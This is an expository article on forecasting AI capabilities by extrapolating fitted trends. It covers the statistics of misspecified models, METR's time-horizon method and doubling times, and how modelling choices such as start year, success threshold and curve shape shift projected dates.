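# Extrapolating AI capability trends when the fitted model is known to be wrong

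## What it means to extrapolate with a model known to be wrong

Trend extrapolation is a standard method for forecasting progress in artificial intelligence. A forecaster scores successive AI systems on the same tests, plots the scores against the systems' release dates, and fits a curve. The forecast is the date at which the extended curve reaches a chosen level, such as the ability to finish unaided a software task that would take an engineer a month. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the RAND Corporation, covers the method alongside expert surveys, prediction markets and projections from computing power. It gives Epoch AI and METR as examples of research organisations that use it.

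Few of the people who fit such curves think that capability follows them exactly. An exponential has no ceiling, and a straight line through test scores eventually passes 100 percent. The curve is a statistical model, a formula with a few adjustable parameters, and forecasters use it because they have to write down something. That can be a sensible thing to do, but it changes what the fitted numbers mean and how much trust the error bars around them deserve. ("Model" is also the everyday word for a language model. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, keep the word for the statistical object, a convention worth copying; the things under measurement are then AI systems.)

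### Measurement, trend and threshold

A forecast that gives a date has three layers, and each can go wrong in its own way. The bottom layer is a measurement, which turns raw test results into one number per AI system. METR's number is the time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that an AI system completes with a stated probability, usually 50 percent. Epoch AI's is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) into a single score. Each number comes from its own fitted model and depends on the analyst's choices in that model. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (METR, March 2026) describes the correction of a mistake in regularisation, a penalty that discourages extreme values of fitted parameters. The correction cut the 50 percent horizons of recent AI systems by up to 20 percent and those of earlier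 systems by less, which slightly flattened the trend. METR warned that its results were growing more sensitive to such choices as AI systems solved more of its tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reports that the capabilities relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure.

The trend model is the assumed curve of measured capability against release date. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) gives METR's trend model as log h = β₀ + β₁·d, where h is the time horizon and d is the release date. The logarithm of the time horizon follows a straight line, so the time horizon itself grows exponentially. A trend model may have the wrong shape from the start. In *What AI can currently do is not the story*, Erdil (2025) points out that benchmark scores are not linear functions of time, and that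 a straight line through the scores on tasks AI systems can barely do might put success decades or centuries away. He thinks extrapolation is more reliable for the pace of progress on tasks where AI systems already have some minimal competence.

A trend model that fits the past well may also fail because the pace changes after the last data point. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports on METR's review of internal data at the AI developer Anthropic. On the company's own benchmark index, progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR cautioned that the index covers easily checked tasks and may overstate the gain, and that the earlier pace may have been unusually slow. If the change is real, though, a slope fitted to data up to October 2025 could not have captured it. Extrapolators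 often acknowledge this limitation. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which set out the method behind Epoch's index, found a trend of 0.55 capability units a year and projected a gain of about 1.65 units by October 2028, but noted that the projection did not account for what drives the trend.

The final element is the threshold, the capability level whose crossing the forecaster dates. Even a perfect curve can give the wrong date if that level doesn't match the event people care about. Sarma and colleagues report a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. These dates are opinions, not the output of fitted curves, but the 69-year gap shows how much a forecast can depend on the wording of its target. Naam similarly argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*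 that time horizons measured on benchmarks overstate the length of real tasks an AI system can finish, because benchmark tasks are tidier than real research work.

### What a misspecified fit estimates

A model is misspecified when no choice of its parameters reproduces the true process. For example, if capability follows a parabola, a straight-line model is misspecified. Fitting software will still report a slope and a standard error, even though there is no true slope to estimate.

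The econometrician Halbert White worked out what such a number estimates in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models*, which appeared in Econometrica (1982). Maximum likelihood, the usual fitting method, picks the parameter values that make the observed data most probable. When the family is wrong, White showed, the estimate still settles on a well-defined limit as data accumulate. The limit is the member of the wrong family closest to the truth, with closeness measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

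D(g‖f) = E_g[log g(X) − log f(X)]

Here g is the true distribution of the data, f is the distribution under the model, and E_g means the average over data drawn from g. The divergence is zero only when f and g coincide. Stanford's lecture notes *MLE under model misspecification* (2016) show why the fit minimises it. With plenty of data, the average log-likelihood approaches E_g[log f(X)], which equals E_g[log g(X)] minus the divergence. The first term does not depend on the parameters, so maximising the likelihood minimises the divergence. For a straight line with normally distributed scatter of constant width, this is the same as ordinary least squares.

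The output of a misspecified model can look unremarkable. Shalizi notes in a review of White's later monograph that the estimates often keep their bell-shaped sampling distribution even when the model is badly misspecified.

The best-fitting line is also "closest" only on average over the dates in the sample, which is the qualification that matters for forecasting. Buja, Berk and colleagues (2014), in *Models as Approximations, Part I*, prove that the best-fitting line depends on where the data lie along the horizontal axis if and only if the true relationship is nonlinear. Two groups could therefore fit the same formula to the same underlying trend, one with data starting in 2019 and the other with data starting in 2023, and get different doubling times without either making a mistake. The follow-up paper, *Models as Approximations II* (2016), defines misspecification as this dependence.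 Buja and colleagues also note that a wrong model looks better over a narrow range, since a short enough piece of almost any smooth curve is nearly straight. A forecaster with a few years of data has only a narrow range to fit, and the dates of interest lie outside it.

### A curve taken for a line

As a made-up example, suppose that the base-2 logarithm of capability is t + 0.1t², where t is the number of years since the first measurement. Each increase of one unit is then one doubling. Growth is faster than exponential, with the doubling time falling from 12 months at the start to about 5.5 months by year six. AI systems are released at even intervals over those six years, and a forecaster who believes growth is exponential fits a straight line to them. The least-squares line is 1.6t − 0.6, which means a doubling every 7.5 months.

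| Year | True value (doublings) | Fitted line | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0 | −0.6 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 3.9 | 4.2 | −0.3 |
| 6 | 9.6 | 9.0 | 0.6 |
| 9 | 17.1 | 13.8 | 3.3 |
| 12 | 26.4 | 18.6 | 7.8 |

Within the data, the line is never off by more than 0.6 doublings. Three years past the end, at year nine, it is off by 3.3 doublings, a factor of about 10 in capability, and after six years by a factor of more than 200. The gap equals 0.1(t − 3)² − 0.3, so it grows with the square of the distance from the middle of the data. If the forecaster fits only the last three years, the slope rises to 1.9 doublings a year and the error at year nine falls to just under 2 doublings, a factor of almost 4.

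Now suppose there are twelve AI systems whose scores scatter around the true curve with a standard deviation of half a doubling. The usual 95 percent confidence interval for the height of the line at year nine then extends about 1.3 doublings either way, but the true value is 3.3 doublings above its centre. The interval covers the height of White's closest line extended to year nine, which is well defined but differs from the true value. With four times as many AI systems, the interval shrinks to about 0.6 doublings either way, around the same wrong value. *Assumption Lean Regression* (2018) makes the general point that approximation discrepancies "do not disappear with more data." A prediction interval, which adds the scatter of single AI systems to the uncertainty about the line, extends just under 2 doublings either way and also misses the true value.

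The best-known robust standard errors come from the sandwich estimator, which computes uncertainty from the observed residuals without assuming that the model is correct. Buja and colleagues show that in large samples these standard errors are valid even when the true relationship is nonlinear. However, they measure only how far the estimated line may be from the line closest to the true relationship. In the example, using them widens the interval at year nine by about 6 percent and leaves its centre unchanged. David Freedman points out in *On the So-Called "Huber Sandwich Estimator" and "Robust Standard Errors"* (2012) that if the model is nearly correct, the usual standard errors are too, so the robust ones are unlikely to help much. King and Roberts argue in *How Robust Standard Errors Expose Methodological Problems They Do Not Fix* (2015) that when the two kinds of standard error differ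 noticeably, it takes considerable optimism to assume that the misspecification has biased nothing else. They argue that a wrong model will bias most quantities of interest with or without the correction.

Adding a t² term would make the model in the example correct, but twelve noisy points are too few to estimate curvature precisely. The standard error of the quadratic coefficient is about 0.05 against a true value of 0.1, so a conventional significance test would miss the curvature more often than not. A forecaster who kept the term anyway would get an interval at year nine of roughly 4 doublings either way, a factor of 16 in each direction. That interval reflects the uncertainty but is too wide for most purposes, while the straight line's interval is narrow and in the wrong place. A compromise is to decide beforehand how much curvature is plausible and widen the straight line's interval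 by the largest bias that much curvature could cause. Allowing for a coefficient of up to 0.1 in either direction adds 3.3 doublings to each side at year nine. The forecaster has to set this limit from judgement about AI development, because there are too few data to estimate it.

### From a doubling time to a date

Under exponential growth the threshold-crossing date has a simple formula. Let H₀ be the capability level at date t₀, D the doubling time and H* the threshold. Capability at date t is H₀·2^((t − t₀)/D). Setting this equal to H* and solving for t gives

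t* = t₀ + D·log₂(H*/H₀)

The logarithm is the number of doublings left before the threshold. If the starting level is too high by a factor k, the computed date is too early by D·log₂(k), where D is the doubling time, no matter how far away the threshold is. An error in the doubling time shifts the date by that error multiplied by the number of doublings left.

METR (2026), in *Time Horizon 1.1*, gives a doubling time of 196 days for the 50 percent time horizon over 2019 to 2025. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of software, gives dates for when the horizon reaches a working week (40 hours), a working month (167 hours) and a working year (2,000 hours). For a hypothetical AI system that starts with an 8-hour horizon, we can compare the effect of a starting estimate that is 20 percent too high, about the size of METR's correction, with the effect of a true doubling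 time that is 30 days longer than the estimate.

| Threshold | Doublings left | Days to crossing at D = 196 | Delay if the start is 20% lower | Delay if D is 30 days longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 hours | 2.3 | 455 | 63 days | 70 days |
| 167 hours | 4.4 | 859 | 63 days | 132 days |
| 2,000 hours | 8.0 | 1,561 | 63 days | 239 days |

The two errors shift the forecast date for a working-week horizon by about the same amount, but for a working-year horizon the error in the doubling time shifts it nearly four times as much as the other error does. Whether a particular AI system's horizon is 20 percent too high therefore matters less for distant dates than it may seem to. The exception is when the correction is larger for recent systems than for old ones, as in METR's case, because it then changes the slope of the trend as well.

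The error in the parabola case can be split the same way. True capability reaches 17.1 doublings at year nine, and the straight line reaches that level at about year eleven, some 25 months late. Four and a half of those months arise because the line is 0.6 doublings too low at the end of the data. The other 20 or so arise because the line has a constant doubling time of 7.5 months over a period when the true average was 4.8 months.

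### Ways of checking a fit

A held-out test scores a fitted model on data not used to fit it. In cross-validation, the analyst divides the data into several parts, often five, and tests the model on each part after fitting it to the others. How useful such a test is for forecasting depends on which data the analyst holds out.

Nguyen and Fithian, for instance, divide the 79 families of related tasks in METR's suite into five groups. They fit success curves (the probability that an AI system completes a task, as a function of how long the task takes a human) to four groups and score the predictions on the fifth. This is a good test of the measurement layer. But the fit does not use release dates, and Nguyen and Fithian say they do not challenge the exponential growth, so a better success curve on unseen tasks is not evidence about next year's AI systems.

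Testing prediction methods on stronger AI systems than they were trained on is harder than the ordinary test, and it can overturn the ranking of methods. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) compares ways of predicting an AI system's full benchmark score from a small subset of the questions. Methods that use patterns among known AI systems do well on similar systems. But when trained on the weaker 50 or 70 percent of systems and tested on the top 30 percent, all but one of these methods did worse than simply taking the average score on randomly chosen questions. The exception was among the poorer methods in the ordinary test.

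A backtest fits the model to data up to some past date and scores it on later data. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) sorts AI systems by release date into four groups, fits on the first and tests on the second, then fits on the first two and tests on the third, and so on. Across six benchmarks, predictions from release date alone had a typical (root-mean-square) error of 0.146, compared with 0.102 for the logarithm of training computation and 0.068 for a composite of other benchmark scores. The comparison somewhat favors the composite because it uses the later systems' actual scores on those other benchmarks, whereas a real forecaster would know only the date.

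In the parabola example, a backtest would have caught the problem. A line fitted to the first three years misses the year-six value by almost 2 doublings, while cross-validation that holds out random parts of the full six years would show errors little larger than the noise. But a backtest is weaker evidence than it looks if the analyst chose the curve after seeing the outcomes. Machine-learning weather models raise the same difficulty. According to *Can we create a 'race to the top' for weather forecasts* (2026), only years after the training data, or forecasts issued in real time, are fully out of sample. Climate modellers also worry that a model may reproduce the recent past for the wrong reasons, so *ClimateBench v2.0* (2026) includes tests against ancient climates very different from today's. AI forecasters have no comparable record to test against, and Sarma and colleagues count the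 lack of resolved forecasts among the main weaknesses of the field.

Probability forecasts need a proper scoring rule, under which a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the true probability. One such rule is the Brier score, (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not; lower is better. If the true probability is 0.7, a forecaster who states 0.7 has an expected score of 0.21, and one who exaggerates to 0.9 has 0.25. Another is the log score, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened. The two differ mostly in how they treat confident mistakes. A forecast of 0.99 for an event that does not happen scores 0.98 on the Brier score, close to its maximum of 1, but 4.6 on the log score, which has no maximum. A proper rule cannot make up for the wrong held-out data, so a good Brier score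 on unseen tasks does not show that a model extrapolates the trend well.

Information criteria compare models without held-out data. They combine the maximised likelihood L with a penalty for each of the k parameters, which offsets a flexible curve's advantage in fitting noise. Akaike's criterion is 2k − 2 ln L, and the Bayesian information criterion is k ln n − 2 ln L for n observations, with lower values better in both. Akaike's criterion estimates, up to a constant, how close the fitted model is to the truth in Kullback–Leibler terms, for new data from the same range of dates as the old. Two curves can therefore tie on either criterion and still give dates years apart for crossing a threshold.

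The shaded band around an extrapolated line usually comes from a bootstrap. The analyst draws a new dataset of the same size from the original points, with replacement, refits the curve, records the crossing date, and repeats this thousands of times. *The Customer Is the Builder* does this 10,000 times with METR's data and reports the 5th to 95th percentiles of the resulting dates. The paper states that its bands reflect variation across the selected AI systems and omit uncertainty in METR's sample of tasks. The bands also omit uncertainty about the shape of the trend, because all 10,000 refits are straight lines on a logarithmic scale. Run on the parabola, the same procedure would produce closely grouped lines, nearly all of them far below the true value at year nine.

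## METR's 2025 trend line and its date for month-long tasks

METR introduced the time horizon in March 2025 in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025). METR timed skilled people on a set of software tasks and ran AI systems released since 2019 on the same tasks. The time horizon of the leading systems had doubled about every seven months. If that pace continued, AI systems would have an even chance of completing a month-long software task by about mid-2029. That date comes from fitting each system's test results separately, then fitting a trend across systems.

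### The time horizon of one AI system

The 170 tasks come from three sources. METR wrote 66 of them for this study. These take a person between 1 and 30 seconds, such as picking the file most likely to contain a password from a list of four names. Another 97 come from HCAST, which contains software, machine-learning and cybersecurity problems that take between a minute and 30 hours. The last seven are machine-learning research problems from RE-Bench, rated at eight hours each. Weak early systems can pass some of the very short tasks. GPT-2, the oldest system in the data, has a time horizon of 2 seconds.

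METR's employees timed themselves on the shortest tasks, and contractors, who averaged about five years of relevant experience, attempted most of the others. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, which one very slow attempt distorts less than it would an ordinary average. Kwa and colleagues had more than 800 timed attempts, but for 21 tasks they had to rely on researchers' estimates. Leaving out failed attempts makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. Kwa and colleagues accepted this bias because many contractors failed for reasons that don't apply to AI systems. For instance, the pay scheme rewarded people for guessing quickly or giving up early and moving on to the next task.

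Each AI system attempts each task about eight times, and every attempt counts as a pass or a fail. A logistic regression, run separately for each system, then fits the success curve

p = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here p is the probability of success, t is the human time for the task, and h and β are estimated for each system. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) rises from 0 to 1 in an S shape. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50 percent time horizon. The slope β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. With h at 60 minutes and β at 0.86, the curve gives 80 percent success on 12-minute tasks and 20 percent on five-hour tasks. A task from a family of n related tasks gets a weight of 1/√n, which keeps large families from dominating the fit.

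The method resembles item response theory, which is used in exam scoring to estimate the ability of test takers and the difficulty of questions together. METR instead fixes each task's difficulty in advance as the logarithm of the time humans take to do it. This gives a result in hours rather than on an abstract scale, and one system's result doesn't depend on how the others did. But it assumes that human time is a good measure of difficulty for AI systems, and the method also assumes a particular shape for the success curve.

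### The trend line and the one-month date

The second fit is an ordinary least-squares line of log time horizon against release date for 12 systems, each at the frontier when it came out. Its slope corresponds to a doubling of the time horizon every 207 days, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. As a rough check using only the two ends of the data, the time horizon rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2 in February 2019 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in April 2025, which is 11.7 doublings in 2,253 days, or one every 193 days.

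The line fits closely, with an R² (the share of the variation that the line accounts for) of at least 0.96. Kwa and colleagues report that linear and hyperbolic curves fit poorly, and they did not use curves with more parameters because these would be likely to overfit 12 points. But a high R² is weak evidence that growth is exponential. Growth in the parabola example above is faster than exponential throughout, yet a straight line through the twelve scattered points would also have an R² of about 0.96. When the measured quantity rises by a factor of several thousand, a straight line accounts for most of the variation in almost any steadily rising curve.

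The confidence interval comes from a hierarchical bootstrap. Each of its 10,000 iterations redraws task families, then tasks within each family, then runs of each task, and repeats both fits. Individual horizons often vary by a factor of two in each direction. The slope varies less because all the systems face the same tasks, so an unusually easy draw raises every horizon and moves the line up without tilting it much. Kwa and colleagues therefore have more confidence in the trend than in the horizon of any one system.

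METR chose a working month, 167 hours, as the threshold because new employees begin to produce economic value after roughly that long, and because the AI researcher Richard Ngo had argued that a system able to outperform most experts given a month would be able to found startups and make new scientific discoveries. The central estimate is mid-2029, with an 80 percent interval about two years wide. The paper's discussion section gives the interval as mid-2028 to mid-2030, but its introduction gives the later date as mid-2031, which doesn't match a two-year width.

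Kwa and colleagues also tested how their choices affected the date. In separate analyses, they resampled the tasks, runs and AI systems, multiplied the human times by random noise, and varied the task weights and regularisation. The weights and regularisation made little difference to the fit. A later note on METR's site by one of the paper's main authors says the noise also had minimal effect. Fitting only systems from 2024 and 2025 shifted the date most, bringing it forward by about two years, with half the probability falling in 2027 or even late 2026. Kwa and colleagues had low confidence in that fit because it used only seven systems.

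None of these analyses allows for a future change in the trend, or for differences between METR's tasks and real work. Kwa and colleagues attribute most of their uncertainty to these two sources, so the two-year interval covers only the smaller part of the uncertainty. A slower trend would delay the date far more than an error in the starting horizon. In their example, where a one-month horizon is 4.8 years away, halving the starting horizon adds 0.6 years, while doubling the doubling time adds 4.8 years.

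### Working out the date by hand

Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 24 February 2025, and METR's January 2026 figures give it a time horizon of 60 minutes. Getting from 1 hour to 167 hours takes log₂(167), or 7.4, doublings. At 207 days each, they would take 1,528 days, until about May 2029. METR later estimated doubling times of 131 days for systems released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024, which would move the date to October 2027 and December 2026 respectively.

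These dates are illustrative, because a fitted line need not pass through any one system's point. Extrapolating back from mid-2029 with a doubling time of 207 days puts the line at about 50 minutes in February 2025, a little below Claude 3.7 Sonnet. That gap equals about two months of growth on the trend, which is small compared with the two and a half years between the earliest and latest dates.

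### How later AI systems compared with the line

The current version of the paper includes o3, so systems released after o3 can serve as a held-out test. The table extends the line from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 60-minute time horizon, doubling every 207 days, and compares it with METR's measurements. The last column shows how many months later the line would have reached each measured value.

| AI system | Released | Line | Measured | Months ahead of the line |
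|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 1.7 hours | 3.6 hours | 7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 2.5 hours | 5.3 hours | 7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 3.2 hours | 12.0 hours | 13 |

The measurements for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5, like the 60-minute starting point, predate METR's March 2026 correction, which lowered some recent horizons by as much as 20 percent. Lowering the two models' horizons by the full 20 percent would leave GPT-5 at 2.9 hours and Opus 4.5 at 4.3 hours, both still well above the line. METR's figure for Opus 4.6, 11 hours 59 minutes, already includes the correction.

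The uncertainty in the slope doesn't explain why the trend line's prediction for Opus 4.6 was too low. Even a doubling time of 166 days, the fast end of the 95 percent confidence interval, would have predicted a horizon of 4.2 hours, and the measured horizon was about three times that. A gap that large implies a change in pace or a large measurement error. A bootstrap over tasks accounts for only some of the measurement error and doesn't allow for a change in pace.

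Measurement error could account for part of the gap. Without the tasks that METR has made public, Opus 4.6's horizon falls by 40 percent, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of that drop comes from removing RE-Bench, which consists mostly of optimisation tasks, and Opus 4.6 is especially good at those. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR suspects that the drop mainly shows how much a few tasks can affect the estimate. Even 7 hours is more than twice the trend line's value, and the line would not have reached it for another eight months.

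The original data contained some warning of this. The point for o3 was already above the long-run trend by more than chance would easily explain (p = 0.006), and Kwa and colleagues wrote that growth might have sped up since 2024. On their tasks, the 2024 systems alone gave a doubling time of 143 days. Extending that pace from Claude 3.7 Sonnet gives 5.3 hours for Opus 4.6, which is closer than 3.2 hours but still less than half of what METR found. The rise from 60 minutes to 12 hours in 346 days is equivalent to one doubling every 97 days.

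Restarting the calculation from Opus 4.6 leaves 3.8 doublings to reach month-long tasks. At the original pace of 207 days per doubling, the projected date moves from May 2029 to April 2028, so a forecaster who updated only the starting point would have moved the date 13 months earlier within a year. At 89 days per doubling, the date barely changes, from December 2026 to January 2027.

### The start year as a modelling choice

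In January 2026 METR re-estimated the trend on a larger suite, TH1.1, which has 228 tasks. Of these, 31 take eight hours or more, up from 14 in the earlier suite. METR reported doubling times for three start years. All of these figures predate the March correction.

| Systems released since | Doubling time, old suite | Doubling time, TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days (162 to 223) | 196 days |
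| 2023 | 165 days (129 to 211) | 131 days (107 to 161) |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The figures in brackets are 95 percent confidence intervals, which METR did not give for every entry. METR did not test any system from before 2023 on the new suite, so the TH1.1 figure for 2019 uses old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5.

All the entries use the same formula but differ in which systems and tasks they include. Moving the start year from 2019 to 2024 on TH1.1 more than halves the doubling time. The confidence intervals barely reflect how much these choices matter. The interval for systems since 2023 on the new suite ends at 161 days, and the interval for systems since 2019 on the old suite begins at 162, so a reader who saw only one would probably think the other estimate unlikely.

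Choosing a start year for the data also means making an assumption about AI progress. Starting in 2019 assumes that one steady process produced both GPT-2 and the coding agents of 2025, and that the same process will continue. Starting in 2024 amounts to putting a break point in that year, discarding everything before it, and assuming that the new pace will last until the threshold. If the difference between the doubling times of 196 and 89 days is more than noise, then Buja and colleagues' result implies that the true trend is curved and that at least one of the two lines extends beyond the period it describes.

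The long window covers a wide range of horizons. One of the main authors argues on METR's site that it hardly matters whether GPT-2's horizon was half a second or 3 seconds, because the slope is about the same either way. The short window is more exposed to errors in the human times, especially for the longest tasks. In TH1.1, people had completed timed attempts at only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and the other lengths are estimates. If these estimates were twice as long as they should be, they would add one doubling at the top of the range. That would be about a twelfth of the rise from GPT-2 to o3, which was nearly 12 doublings, but about a sixth of the rise from GPT-4o (May 2024) to Claude Opus 4.5, which was about six. METR's Tom Cunningham has raised this concern about the apparent acceleration of 2025.

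When Kwa and colleagues applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs from open-source projects, they got a doubling time of around 70 days. It was probably this short partly because the people who labelled the tasks had underestimated how long the easiest ones take. In a few trials, fixes labelled as taking under 15 minutes took METR's contractors about 33 minutes on average. Underestimating the time for easy tasks lowers the horizons of weak systems, which makes the trend steeper.

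The choice of tasks can also change the slope of the trend line. When METR switched from its old suite to TH1.1, its estimates fell by 35 and 57 percent for two versions of GPT-4 and rose by 55 percent for GPT-5 and 11 percent for Opus 4.5. Lower estimates for early models and higher ones for recent models shortened the doubling time since 2023 from 165 to 131 days. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, so the two suites measure slightly different trends.

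The main disagreement affecting the forecast is about why growth was faster after 2024. Kwa and colleagues suggest that developers had begun to use reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, to make AI systems better at long sequences of actions. That could keep growth fast, or it could be a one-time gain that ends when the easy improvements run out. *METR time horizons now 10x year* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, predicts slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of spending on computing. If that is right, the 2024 line is too steep after the slowdown and the 2019 line starts too low, so neither gives the right date.

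More data have not settled the matter. Dror Poleg, who charts METR's results, gives doubling times of about 188 days for the whole period and 129 days since 2023. His data run to April 2026, so these figures come after the correction. Opus 4.6 was nearly four times above the old line, but it is one point among many, and the long-run estimate has moved by only a few percent. A long-window fit this stable would take years to reflect a lasting change of pace, even though its stability makes it look reliable.

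### Which success rate, and whose month

All the dates so far are for 50 percent success. Kwa and colleagues also computed 80 percent horizons, which are four to six times shorter but double at nearly the same rate, every 204 days. Closing that gap takes 2 to 2.6 doublings, which delays the one-month date by 13 to 17 months. An extrapolation starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet then gives a date between May and September 2030.

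The success curve gives a formula for other levels. Solving it for the task length at which success equals p gives a horizon of h·((1 − p)/p)^(1/β). If β stays the same from one system to the next, the p horizon reaches any threshold later than the 50 percent horizon does by

(D/β)·log₂(p/(1 − p))

where D is the doubling time. The table uses D = 207 days and β = 0.86, the slope at which the 80 percent horizon is five times shorter than the 50 percent one.

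| Required success | Horizon shorter by a factor of | One-month date |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | May 2029 |
| 80% | 5 | August 2030 |
| 90% | 13 | June 2031 |
| 95% | 31 | February 2032 |
| 99% | 209 | September 2033 |

The lower rows come from the formula, with few data to support them. According to the note on METR's site, measuring a 99 percent horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths, with errors in well under 1 percent of them. If 2 percent of the tasks were broken, no AI system could score above 98 percent, and every 99 percent horizon would come out as zero. Because the curve has only two parameters, even the 80 percent horizon is not fully independent of the 50 percent one, and a system that improves on its hardest tasks can end up with a lower 80 percent horizon.

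One could also forecast when AI systems will be as reliable as people. Kwa and colleagues applied their method to the contractors and got a human time horizon of about 1.5 hours, although they had paid people for up to eight hours per task and expected a figure near that. They consider the result artificially low because of the pay scheme, so the fact that o3 had passed 1.5 hours by April 2025 does not show that AI systems had matched software engineers. But the result does show that 50 percent is not always an easier standard than human performance, since on the longer tasks often fewer than half of the contractors' attempts succeeded. If skilled people completed, say, 30 percent of month-long tasks under test conditions, then by the formula AI systems would match them about ten months before reaching 50 percent.

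The date also depends on who would take a month to do the task. METR's contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers to fix a handful of issues in METR's own code, and the AI systems' results fitted the contractors' times better. If the threshold is a month of work by someone who already knows the project, it is 2.3 to 4.2 doublings further away, which adds 16 to 28 months at a doubling time of 207 days. The kind of work affects the date even more. METR found similar growth rates in several other domains, but horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter, which adds three to four years at the same doubling time.

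On its page of current measurements, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR warns against several misreadings of a time horizon. The horizon is not how long an AI system can work on its own. AI systems usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. An eight-hour horizon does not mean that AI can automate all jobs, because most jobs involve other people, prior knowledge and goals that no program can score. Nor does a 50 percent horizon mean that an AI system has an even chance of success on every task of that length. GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

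METR also acknowledges in the note on its site that every task in the suite is self-contained, whereas most work that takes people months involves collaboration. Because the suite contains no tasks with repeated human interaction, METR says the measurements don't show whether an AI system with a three-year horizon could replace a person who gets regular feedback from a manager or could do the whole job alone. The same uncertainty applies to a one-month horizon, even if the predicted date for it is right.

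## The curve behind each data point on METR's chart

Each point on METR's chart is an estimate read off a fitted success curve. If the curve has the wrong shape, the point will be too high or too low, and the error carries over into the trend line. METR's March 2026 note on its modelling assumptions, written by Alexander Barry, compares the official curve with eleven alternatives. The choice matters most for Claude Opus 4.6, which had the longest horizon at the time and so came closest to the point where the suite runs out of tasks.

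### How failures on easy tasks move the horizon

Rearranged, METR's formula for the success curve makes the log-odds of success a straight line in the logarithm of task length:

log(p/(1 − p)) = β(log h − log t)

As before, t is the time a human takes to do the task. The horizon h and the slope β determine the whole curve, so a system's results on ten-second tasks affect the estimate of how well it does on ten-hour tasks.

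On tasks much shorter than h, the curve predicts almost certain success, but real AI systems occasionally fail trivial tasks. These failures weigh heavily in a maximum likelihood fit, because a failure to which the curve gave probability p lowers the log-likelihood by −ln p, which is large when p is small. Suppose a system has a 60-minute horizon and fails 2 of 20 attempts at one-minute tasks. A curve with β = 1.69 predicts 99.9 percent success on those tasks, and the 20 attempts lower its log-likelihood by 13.8. A curve with β = 0.72 predicts 95 percent success, and the same attempts lower its log-likelihood by only 6.9. Unless the steep curve fits the results on longer tasks much better, the fitted curve will be close to the shallow one. Both curves have h at 60 minutes, but the 80 percent horizon is 26 minutes on the steep curve and 9 minutes on the shallow one.

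Flattening the curve also moves the 50 percent horizon, h. The best fit makes the weighted average of the predicted success rates equal the weighted average of the observed ones. For a strong system, most tasks in the suite are shorter than h, so flattening the curve lowers their predicted success rates, and h has to rise to restore the average. For a weak system, most tasks are longer than h, so flattening raises the predictions and h has to fall. The suite has no tasks longer than 30 hours, so few results constrain the far end of a strong system's curve. Since May 2026, METR has warned on its page of current measurements that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its present tasks.

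Barry demonstrated the effect by changing Opus 4.6's record to count every attempt at tasks under 15 minutes as a success. The edited record is strictly better than the real one, yet the 50 percent horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The 80 percent horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours. No other system's 50 percent horizon fell substantially under the same edit.

The regularisation mistake that METR corrected on 3 March 2026 also worked by flattening curves. Instead of maximising the log-likelihood alone, the old code maximised

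C × log-likelihood − β²

with C set to 10. The second term charges the fit for steepness, so every curve came out slightly too shallow. This generally lowered 80 percent horizons. It also lowered the 50 percent horizons of weak systems and raised those of strong ones, which is why the correction cut recent horizons by up to 20 percent. METR's code still contains the penalty, but C is now 100,000 and the term has no practical effect.

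### Other curves for the same results

Several of Barry's alternatives make the fit less sensitive to failures on easy tasks. One multiplies the predicted success rate by 0.995, so the curve always allows for an occasional slip. He based the figure loosely on human reliability research suggesting that people fail trivial tasks once in every 100 or 200 tries. Another uses a Cauchy curve, which approaches 100 percent much more slowly than the logistic. A third borrows the Weibull curve from survival analysis and treats a failed task as a death. Others keep the logistic or Cauchy shape but minimise squared error, which reduces the influence of predictions near 0 and 1. His alternatives also include non-parametric methods, which assume no formula for the curve as a whole. Isotonic regression, for instance, requires only that success never rises as tasks get longer.

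For Opus 4.6, the reasonable methods differ by a factor of about 1.5 in the 50 percent horizon and 2 in the 80 percent horizon. Most of them lower the 50 percent horizon and raise the 80 percent horizon. Other systems' estimates generally move less. Nearly all of these results fall inside METR's published confidence intervals, but this is a weak test because the intervals often extend a factor of two in each direction.

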